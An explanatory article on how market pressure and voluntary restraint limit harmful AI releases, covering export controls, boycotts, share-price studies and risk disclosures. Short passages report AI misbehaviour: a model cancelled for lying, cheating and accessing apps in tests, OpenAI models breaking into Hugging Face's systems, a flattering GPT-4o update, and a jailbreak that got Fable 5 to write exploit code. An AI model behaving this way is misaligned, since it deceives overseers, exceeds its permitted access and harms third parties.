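# Market pressure and voluntary restraint as limits on harmful AI deployment

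## What restraint without regulation means

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) largely decide for themselves when and in what form to release a new system to the public. In the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no federal agency licenses AI models before release. Companies still sometimes delay, cancel or withdraw a system, or limit it to a few chosen users. Such a decision is *voluntary restraint* when no law or order compels it. What stops a company from releasing a harmful AI system when no rule forbids it?

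Without regulation, market pressure may be part of what keeps a company from releasing a harmful AI system. *Market pressure* is the gain or loss of customers, investors, staff or business partners that a company expects from a decision. *Reputational pressure* is the part that comes from what people think of the company. A company may also hold back because it promised to, or because its leaders believe that release would be wrong. But companies have "extremely strong commercial incentives to launch fast", Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios in an email quoted in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

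Restraint takes four main forms. A *pause* temporarily stops work on a system or its release. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A *cancellation* ends the plan to release a system. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra that September because of its behaviour in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). A *withdrawal* removes a system or feature that people could already use. The feature may even be a safeguard. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, by Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describes how Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026 with a hidden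 mechanism that worsened its answers on advanced AI research, then removed the mechanism after users protested. *Restricted access* lets only some people use a system. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because it feared cyberattacks, according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*.

One model can pass through several of these. OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than a month after the pause began. But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) noted that OpenAI limited the strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers.

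### From closed to open

The core of a modern AI system is its *model weights*, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. *Code* means the programs that train or run the model, and together with a description of the training it helps others build a copy. A company can keep all of this private and still sell a *hosted service*, in which the model runs on machines the company controls and users reach it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send it requests. This is called *structured access* if the developer controls and monitors the service and can cut people off. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download.

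Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options on a scale of six levels, with examples from 2018 to 2022.

| Level | What people outside the company get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | Larger or stronger versions step by step | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted access | Input and output through the developer's interface | Midjourney |
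| API access | Requests from their own programs, sometimes further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, though not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Unlike the others in the series, staged release describes movement along the scale more than a position on it; GPT-2 ended up downloadable. Solaiman also treats gating, or whether a developer admits everyone or only selected people, as a separate choice. Gating works better for a service than for a file, because a user who has the file can pass it on. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

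The most important step for restraint is moving from API access to downloadable weights. With API access, the developer can watch for misuse, limit how much anyone uses the model, and withdraw it. Once people can download the weights, they can disable the safety filters, and nobody can recall the files. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as his reason for delaying an open-weight model in July 2025. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

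Solaiman sees risks in keeping a system closed. Outsiders find a closed system harder to audit, and keeping it closed leaves power with the few companies that can afford to build such systems. A company that withholds a model therefore disadvantages researchers and users as well as itself, and any assessment of the benefit has to take this into account.

### Harm to outsiders

*Harm to outsiders*, which economists call an externality, falls on people other than the company and its customers. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another, which also played a key role, was a model that OpenAI had not released and has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). So a developer can injure a third party through *internal use*, meaning its own use of an unreleased model, and withholding the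 release would not have prevented that. For this reason among others, Toner would have someone assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, say every quarter, instead of relying on assessment at release.

Restraint without regulation matters here because customers press a company mainly about problems that affect them directly, such as wrong answers, high prices and needless refusals. When the danger falls on someone else, customers' interests can even favour less restraint. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic conceded that many users found its safeguards against the use of Fable 5 in cyberattacks too broad. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, a policy that, in its words, "carries real costs for us with customers". Both protect potential victims of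 hacking, many of whom pay Anthropic nothing, so a company that listened only to its customers would have had a reason to loosen the measures.

Harm to outsiders never automatically puts pressure on the company responsible, so anyone who argues that market pressure limits harmful AI must show how it would. The pressure could come from press coverage or from employees who object. Sometimes a customer is also a potential victim. A bank, for example, may want a powerful model for its own security team but fear what a thief could do with it.

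### Who made the decision

A company's decision to hold back an AI system is *unprompted* if no authority is involved, *anticipatory* if the company acts because it expects regulation or a lawsuit, and *compelled* if it is obeying an order. Unprompted and anticipatory decisions both count as voluntary restraint, but they are evidence for different things, because legislators deserve some of the credit when a company holds back because it expects a law.

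Unprompted restraint can look the same from outside as restraint prompted by the prospect of regulation. OpenAI paused Astra under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. But that same week, officials had briefed companies on a plan for evaluating models before release. The AI Kill Switch Act was also before Congress. It would require developers to be able to switch off, slow or suspend any model they run, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The pause was probably unprompted, since the bill would not by itself have kept Astra off the market and OpenAI pointed to its own policy, but this is uncertain.

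### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

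At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Sources told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

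Anthropic was compelled to take that last step. It went further than the wording of the order, but it was the only way to obey, and Anthropic said publicly that it disagreed because, in its view, a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. The order's legal basis is less clear, though doubts about its legality would not make compliance voluntary. The government did not publish the directive, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* could only infer that it most likely rested on the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs an export licence.

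Anthropic may have had a chance to withdraw Fable 5 on request before the government imposed the controls. In Ball's reconstruction, officials first demanded that the company take the model down, Anthropic left it up, and the government then imposed the controls. Ball stresses how little of this is clear.

The order ended in steps. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique Amazon had found over 99% of the time, but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding work. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises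 a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic's later caution under those terms is thus at least partly anticipatory, because no order is in force but the company knows what a new one would look like.

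### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI's next release is harder to classify. On June 25, with Fable 5 still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners. Lutnick had spoken to Altman the day before and, according to Gizmodo, advised against even a staggered launch until other agencies had signed off. OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer".

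OpenAI was under no formal order. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3(b) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models. The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, so it did not yet exist in late June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) described the preview as a short-term step taken at the government's request, and added that such a process should not become the long-term default. When the company announced a public launch for July 9, a White House official denied that the administration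 had cleared it, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026).

Critics doubted this. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab describing the government's recent interventions as "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Ball had argued after the Fable order that every leading developer now needed government approval in practice, whatever the executive order said. The timing supports them. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced OpenAI's main rival to take its best models offline, so OpenAI could hardly treat a request from the same government as an ordinary one.

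OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 fits best among anticipatory decisions, although the company had been showing the model to officials for about a month, since before the action against Anthropic, and gave a safety reason of its own for a phased release. It said that the model had not reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in tests, but that tests cannot capture every way people might use it. The preview counts as voluntary restraint under the definition, but it is poor evidence that customers or investors restrain anyone. OpenAI called it "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that its commercial interest was in ending the restrictions.

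### Three questions for any case

Even when it is clear who made a decision, there is still the question of whether the company would have acted without pressure. Anthropic plainly would not have switched off Fable 5. For GPT-5.6, the reports differ. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* cites Politico's report that OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict the model, whereas Gizmodo, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI presented a staggered plan before Lutnick's call. But that plan followed weeks of talks with officials, so it does not show what OpenAI would have done alone. The same difficulty arises when the pressure comes from customers or critics, because companies seldom publish the plans they abandon.

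*Did the restraint last?* Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days. A short delay can still be useful if the company uses it to fix a fault, but it only postpones the release if the same system then goes unchanged to the same people. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, and OpenAI used its preview for further testing.

Whether the harm fell is the hardest question to answer, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic ran part of that comparison for Fable 5. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report, and every model that Anthropic tried could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it holds, attackers who wanted this particular help were barely hindered during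 those 19 days, while people who used Fable 5 to repair software lost a good tool. However, the test covered only one technique, so it does not show what a more serious bypass might have unlocked had the model stayed up. There is no similar comparison for the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI described the safeguards it was testing but did not estimate the attacks that the delay prevented.

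## Whether customers and investors make unsafe AI unprofitable

The US government had a hand in both the Fable 5 shutdown and the GPT-5.6 preview, so neither shows how a company behaves when it has only customers and investors to fear. One common view is that it will be careful anyway, because unsafe products lose money. That argument has five premises:

1. People notice the harm that an AI system does.
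2. They trace it to the company that made or ran the system.
3. Those who notice can withhold money from that company.
4. The company loses more this way than it gained by releasing early.
5. Its managers foresee the loss and hold back.

If any of these is false, the pressure fails at that point. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the argument some general support by warning that misuse and malfunctions can "erode trust and impede adoption". But the warning is about trust in AI as a whole, and a company that damages the whole industry's reputation bears only part of the resulting loss.

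### From harm to lost money

Outsiders learn of many AI incidents that companies don't disclose. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,001 incidents in which AI systems caused harm between January 2016 and September 2026, drawn from three public databases that rely on press coverage. Companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents that could be compared with their filings. But databases built from news reports omit incidents that journalists didn't cover. Someone who loses their savings to a scam may never learn that an AI system wrote the messages, and Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe such crimes are.

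Harm is easiest to trace to a company when the company ran the model itself. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, the public learned which OpenAI models were responsible. Tracing is much harder when a criminal uses a model, since a fake video does not show which company's model made it. Of the 3,828 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues classed as malicious use, the records for 1,706 (about 45%) list no organisation that provided or deployed the system. The developer of an open-weight model may not know that its model was used either, because it keeps no record of what people do with the file.

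Customers can credibly threaten to leave an AI company. A ChatGPT subscriber, for example, can cancel in minutes and find several similar services. However, many victims of harmful AI, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake video, are not customers and cannot put pressure on the company by cancelling.

Shareholders can sell their shares on the market only if the company is publicly traded. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 have no recorded link to a company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees publicly traded companies in the United States. OpenAI, which the researchers left out of their comparison because it is private, was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. Investors in private companies can refuse to put in more money, but they negotiate privately, and no daily share price reflects their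 displeasure.

### Reputation as a guarantee of quality

Rushing may still be profitable for a company even if everyone knows what it did and its customers can leave. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when it would not be. They imagined a market in which no court enforces promises and managers care only about money. Buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, but they know who sold them the product and tell every other buyer at no cost. A company that passes off poor goods as good ones therefore makes an extra profit only once, because nobody then trusts it with any purchase they cannot check in advance.

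Klein and Leffler showed that the threat of losing future sales may not be enough to keep a company honest. In a perfectly competitive market, the price falls until it just covers the cost of making good products. An honest company then has no future profit to lose, so cheating is always more profitable. Honesty is the more profitable choice only if the price is high enough to leave a surplus in every future period.

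Call the surplus from one period of honest trading *h*, the surplus from one period of cheating *c*, and the interest rate *r*. Honest trading can continue indefinitely, so its surplus is worth *h*/*r* today. The single payment from cheating arrives at the end of the period and is worth *c*/(1 + *r*). The company stays honest if

*h*/*r* > *c*/(1 + *r*), which is the same as *c*/*h* < (1 + *r*)/*r*.

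At a real interest rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so cheating for one period is profitable only if it brings in more than 21 times the surplus of an honest period. Even a modest margin therefore protects quality well. Fierce price competition, which customers usually welcome, weakens this protection, and a margin of zero removes it.

Klein and Leffler argue that new competitors attracted by a surplus do not compete it away because companies spend it on things they cannot resell, such as a brand, advertising or specialised equipment. A company loses that money if its customers leave, so customers can treat the spending as a deposit, and heavy advertising is a sign that the company will probably keep its promises. By this reasoning, the large AI developers have been increasing their deposits. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary of data from the market research firm Sensor Tower,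 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each increased their US advertising by more than 800% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

The assumptions fit AI less well. If buyers forget past failures, or newcomers arrive who have not heard about them, cheating becomes more profitable and the company needs a larger profit margin to stay honest. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in three years, so many of its customers are newcomers. Klein and Leffler also note that when buyers cannot tell which company made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales and each company has less reason to take care. This applies to the misuse incidents in which nobody could name the system's provider.

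### A simplified condition for holding back

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers always find out and that the cheating company loses all its future profit. Both assumptions can be relaxed in a simplified condition, which is not in their paper but follows the same logic. A company holds back if

*q* × *L* × *V* > *g*.

Here *q* is the chance that the company is found out, *L* is the share of its future profit it then loses, *V* is the present value of that future profit, and *g* is what it gains by rushing. In Klein and Leffler's case, *q* and *L* both equal 1.

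In an example with invented numbers, a company's future profit is worth $1,000 million. It would lose a fifth of this if customers learned that it had released an unsafe model (*L* = 0.2), and it gains $150 million (*g*) by releasing now instead of finishing its tests. If the chance of being found out (*q*) is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × $1,000 million = $60 million, and the company releases. If the chance is 0.9, the expected loss is $180 million, and it waits. The decision changes at *q* = 0.75. If customers are more forgiving and *L* is only 0.1, the company releases even when it is certain to be found out, because it expects to lose at most $100 million. The gain *g* also depends on rivals, since the company loses more by waiting when one of them is about to release.

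This condition does not include harm to outsiders. The result is the same whether the model does $10 million or $10 billion of damage to people who have never dealt with the company. Greater harm matters only if it raises *q* or *L*, perhaps because a larger disaster brings more press coverage or disgusts more customers.

Rare disasters are a further problem. Suppose the release has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that bankrupts the company. Then *q* is 0.05 and *L* is 1, the expected loss is $50 million, and the company still releases. It would make the same decision if the catastrophe were ten times worse, because it cannot lose more than everything it has. Market pressure is therefore likely to work better against frequent, visible faults than against the unlikely but extreme harms that developers cite for withholding their most capable models.

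### How far share prices fall

Share prices give a rough estimate of *L*, since they reflect what investors expect a company to earn. An *event study* takes a company's share return on each day around a news event and subtracts the return expected from the whole market's movement. The sum of these daily differences is the *cumulative abnormal return*.

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell, with larger drops at smaller companies and in more recent years. Accuracy failures cost shareholders most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order makes sense if investors are counting the company's losses and not the harm done. A customer who gets wrong answers may stop paying, but an unfair system often harms the people the customer uses it to judge, such as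 job applicants. Most leading AI developers are large, so this pressure may be weaker on them.

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found a much larger average abnormal loss, 21.04%, among five US financial companies in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. Five companies are far too few to support a general estimate, because one large loss could account for most of the average. If four had lost 5% and the fifth 85%, the average would still have been 21%. The companies with incidents also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than others, which might be a result of the incidents or of existing problems.

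Research on hacking, where the samples are larger, gives more reason for doubt. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, covers news of cyber incidents at listed companies from 2012 to 2022. The market-wide average abnormal return was about −0.89%, which was highly significant by the usual statistical tests but not after the researchers corrected for two problems that make those tests overstate significance. Share prices swing more widely around an incident, and the prices of similar companies move together, so incidents at similar companies are not independent pieces of evidence.

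A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that the effect is zero, and some incidents clearly did lower company value. Data breaches cost companies 1.3% of their value on average, or about $1.9 billion, and incidents at health companies cost 5.2%. Maréchal and colleagues found no evidence of such losses from ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. These incidents are only loosely comparable to AI failures, because the companies were mostly victims of an attack, not makers of a dangerous product. Still, an event study of 120 AI failures has the same statistical problems, and they are more severe in a study of five companies.

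These results suggest that the *L* of 0.2 in the illustration was high. With *L* at 0.013, the average for a data breach, the imaginary company would lose $13 million even if discovery were certain, against a gain of $150 million. The same percentage loss would outweigh that gain only for a company with future profits worth over $11.5 billion. The largest developers are worth far more than this, so a small percentage loss can be a large sum for them, though they also stand to gain more from an early release.

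Investors also seem to react before anything has gone wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, treated the launch of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 as the moment investors became aware of the technology's dangers as well as its uses. They studied US listed companies but excluded technology companies, to focus on businesses that use AI rather than develop it. They sorted the companies by their existing ESG ratings, which score how a company handles environmental, social and governance matters.

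In their model, the chance that a company suffers an AI-related accident, such as a data breach or a discrimination lawsuit, is

*p* = *p*₀ + *ηz*(1 − *s*)².

*p*₀ is a basic risk that all companies share, *z* measures how much AI the company uses, *s* measures how well it manages social risks on a scale from 0 to 1, and *η* sets how strongly bad management raises the danger. Because 1 − *s* is squared, improving from *s* = 0 to *s* = 0.5 removes three quarters of the extra risk, and improving from there to perfect management removes only the last quarter. Under the model, investors would therefore penalise the worst-managed companies and barely distinguish among the rest.

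Share prices fitted this. From one trading day before the launch to ten days after it, the worst-rated fifth of companies had abnormal returns of −2.9% and the best-rated fifth about +1%. The worst fifth also trailed the middle fifth by 2.3 percentage points, while differences among the higher-rated fifths were small. The effect was stronger at companies with more exposure to AI and came mainly from the social part of the rating, especially privacy and data security. Analysts did not cut their profit forecasts for the badly rated companies, but the price of options that insure against a steep fall in their shares rose, so investors apparently demanded a higher return for holding riskier shares. Badly rated companies fell behind again when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, which raised doubts about safety but brought no news about what AI could do.

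This is good evidence that markets punish carelessness in advance, since a company that must offer investors a higher return finds it more expensive to raise money. But the higher return also rewards investors for holding careless companies. Among companies with high exposure to AI, an investor who bought the worst-rated fifth and bet against the best-rated fifth would have earned about 55% from January 2023 to December 2024. The "social risk" in Ceccarelli and Wang's model is a risk to the company, so injury to others counts only if it leads to fines, lawsuits or a damaged reputation. The study also leaves out technology companies, so it does not test whether investors restrain OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

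*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to measure news about four kinds of AI risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. At least one of these risks affected the returns that investors required, but investors did not treat all four alike. Heavy news about misinformation tended to coincide with more attention from policymakers and less uncertainty about AI policy, so investors may partly have been reacting to the rules they expected.

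### What companies warn their investors about

It is hard to observe whether managers foresee a loss, but SEC rules require public companies to disclose *material* risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. The share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, that named AI as such a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to Conference Board figures that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. Managers therefore appear to have noticed that AI could cost them money.

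Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these warnings match the harm that happens. They gathered 18,229 filings from 328 companies and used language models to sort both the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, checking samples against a human coder. For each of the 1,901 incidents with suitable filings, they looked for a warning about that type of risk before and after the incident. In 845 cases the company had warned both times. In 99 it added the warning only afterwards, and in 7 it dropped an earlier one. In the other 950, half of the total, the type of risk appeared in neither filing.

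Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of *system failures*, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or falls to an attack, but for only 2% of incidents involving harm to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings already covered the type of risk in the chatbot incident, but they did not cover the type in the search incident, either before or after it happened. Even when companies disclosed a risk, they often named only themselves as the injured party, as they did for 245 of 383 disclosed incidents involving unsafe or failing AI systems.

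Companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk for 42% of fraud and manipulation incidents, even though one might expect fraud to worry investors. In most of that 42%, someone outside the company misused the system, for example to run fake celebrity advertisements on Facebook, and the scam's victims bore the loss. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what third parties post, so little of that loss fell on the company.

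Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although for harm to society at large it was still 96% from 2024 on. A missing warning does not prove that managers were unaware of the risk, since a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company of Alphabet's size. A warning is also weak evidence of foresight, because lawyers can write a general sentence about AI risks without anyone changing a product. In 45% of the cases where a company warned of the risk both before and after the incident, it left the passage unchanged.

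Whether disclosure makes companies safer is less clear. US mines had fewer injuries after their operators had to publish safety records in financial filings, which suggests that disclosure can help. But when AI companies acted after an incident, Allmendinger and colleagues trace the change to regulators, courts or the press. They also cite work by Jiang and colleagues showing that share prices react less to an incident if the company had disclosed the risk. Disclosure may therefore reduce the market penalty that is supposed to make companies careful.

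### Customers for and against a flattering chatbot

Market pressure limits unsafe AI only if customers and investors punish unsafe products hard enough, and sometimes customers want the product that worries people. OpenAI saw customers react both ways to one model, GPT-4o, within a few months.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. This tendency, which researchers call *sycophancy*, can be dangerous if the model praises a bad plan or agrees with a delusion. Many users complained that the flattery made the model unusable, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), and OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. The argument for market discipline holds up well here because the fault was obvious, everyone knew whose model it was, and the people it annoyed were paying customers.

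In August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This time users protested the removal. Altman soon announced that paying users would get GPT-4o back, and in October he promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality "more like what people liked about 4o". He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examines posts from the protest movement, which called itself Keep4o. Users described using GPT-4o for companionship, creative work and practical help, and some wrote about losing a relationship. They circulated petitions and discussed moving to other companies' models.

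OpenAI did not bring back the April update itself, and many of these users had harmless reasons to prefer the older model. But the company now knew that it could lose subscribers by removing a warm and agreeable chatbot. In the simplified condition, that loss belongs in *g*, on the side that favours release. The loss is also largest among the most attached users, who may include the people an agreeable chatbot could harm. The customers who objected to Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 also added to the pressure towards release, but they did so because the safeguards interrupted their work.

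### The move from ChatGPT to Claude in 2026

Customers sometimes act for other people's sake. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted military use of Anthropic's Claude models and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused. At the end of the month OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the deal as effectively replacing Anthropic in classified settings. Opponents feared that the military would use the models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) reports that a boycott campaign called QuitGPT mobilised over 1.5 million people.

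Many users reacted immediately. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday, February 28, compared with the day before, according to Sensor Tower data reported by Lee (2026) in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude's US downloads grew by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, when it reached first place in Apple's US app store. From March 1 to 5, Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT.

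These percentages exaggerate the damage to OpenAI, because they compare one day with another and ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. On Sunday, March 1, ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily users in the US than a week earlier, and its worldwide daily users grew the next day.

The Pentagon agreement was also not the only cause. Some people who left ChatGPT pointed to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting President Trump, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Claude was already rising before OpenAI announced the agreement. It ranked 124th in Apple's US store on January 28, and Lee's figures imply it had climbed about 100 places by February 22. Rivals had also been catching up with ChatGPT for months. In early February, Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk's Grok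 had reached 15.2% of the app market, up from 1.6% a year earlier.

Part of the shift lasted. ChatGPT regained its lead in daily downloads after March 5 and kept it, but in June Huang found the gap still much narrower than before March. Claude's share of the US market had grown from 4.4% to nearly 14% in a year. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports that Claude had 10.3% of the worldwide market and 245 million monthly users by the end of May. Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share had fallen to 46.4%. But Gemini held 27.7% even though Google had not refused the Pentagon anything, and Huang credits Gemini's growth to its place in Android phones and Google's other services. It is therefore impossible to say how much of Claude's gain came from users' conscience rather than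 from better models or more advertising.

ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in May, and in the third quarter it overtook TikTok as the world's highest-earning app, according to 吳 (2026), in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*. Claude rose two places in the same ranking, to eighth. A November ranking, 非凡产研's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026), put Claude at 8% of ChatGPT's app users but 21.8% of the revenue. Both companies therefore prospered with consumers, although Anthropic had refused the Pentagon and OpenAI had accepted.

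*Pathways to AGI* interprets the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and commercial interest may align better than critics had assumed. That is reasonable for this one decision, because a well-known company refused a well-known customer in public and nobody had to discover a hidden fault or trace it to its source. When a company quietly spends two more months testing a model, customers see nothing comparable to reward.

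The pressure led OpenAI to change the terms of the deal but not to give up the contract. Within days Altman called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy", admitted that the company should not have rushed to announce it, and said that it was adding explicit language against domestic surveillance, according to WrittenlyHub's *1.5 Million Users Are Quitting ChatGPT*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, valued the contract at up to $200 million. Under the simplified condition, OpenAI's decision to keep it is puzzling at first, because a permanent loss of 2% of future profit would outweigh $200 million for any company whose future profits are worth more than $10 billion, and investors valued OpenAI at many times that. OpenAI may have judged that most of the customers would come back, or that few of those who left had been paying. It may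 also have valued its standing with the government well above the contract fee.

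## How public criticism leads a company to withdraw an AI system

The boycott of ChatGPT led OpenAI to amend its Pentagon contract but not to end it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs 40 other campaigns against software that critics considered harmful, from chatbots to facial recognition. In 24 of them, the organisation in charge gave up the system altogether.

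Johnson and colleagues call this outcome *abandonment*. An organisation abandons a system when it stops designing, developing or using it because of harm the system has done or might do. The term covers both cancellation before launch and withdrawal afterwards, including cases in which a court forced the owner to stop. Most owners who stopped did so by choice, but many of them were public bodies, which have no customers or investors to lose.

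The researchers read every incident that three public databases had listed before January 2024. They added campaigns found through earlier research, conversations with activists and academics, and searches for cases outside the United States and Europe. They then picked 40 cases that covered different fields and had enough public records to build a timeline, and stopped when further cases revealed no new kinds of event.

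The 60% figure (24 out of 40) is not a success rate. Complaints that no journalist noticed leave little public record, so the campaigns most likely to have failed are also the most likely to be missing. The researchers also counted a system as abandoned if even one user gave it up. PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, counts as abandoned even though some of the dozens of US police departments that used it kept it.

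### The Tessa chatbot

Johnson and colleagues divide the path to abandonment into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Campaigns can skip a phase or return to an earlier one. The chatbot Tessa went through the sequence in about a week.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, released Tessa in February 2022 as a free "wellness bot" for people worried about eating and body image. Fifteen months later, in May 2023, the public broadcaster NPR reported that NEDA had fired its helpline staff after they decided to form a union, and that it planned to send people to Tessa instead. In other campaigns, the public at first doesn't know that the system exists. Pittsburgh's police had tried out crime-prediction software for more than a year before residents learned of it from a research paper.

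In the *diagnosis* phase, critics collect evidence. For Tessa, one activist did this in a few conversations and, five days after NPR's report, published screenshots of the chatbot giving advice that might trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories and losing weight. Diagnosis is far harder when outsiders cannot use the system. When Missouri planned to allocate home care with an algorithm, legal aid groups and researchers could estimate its effects only by working with nurses who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients.

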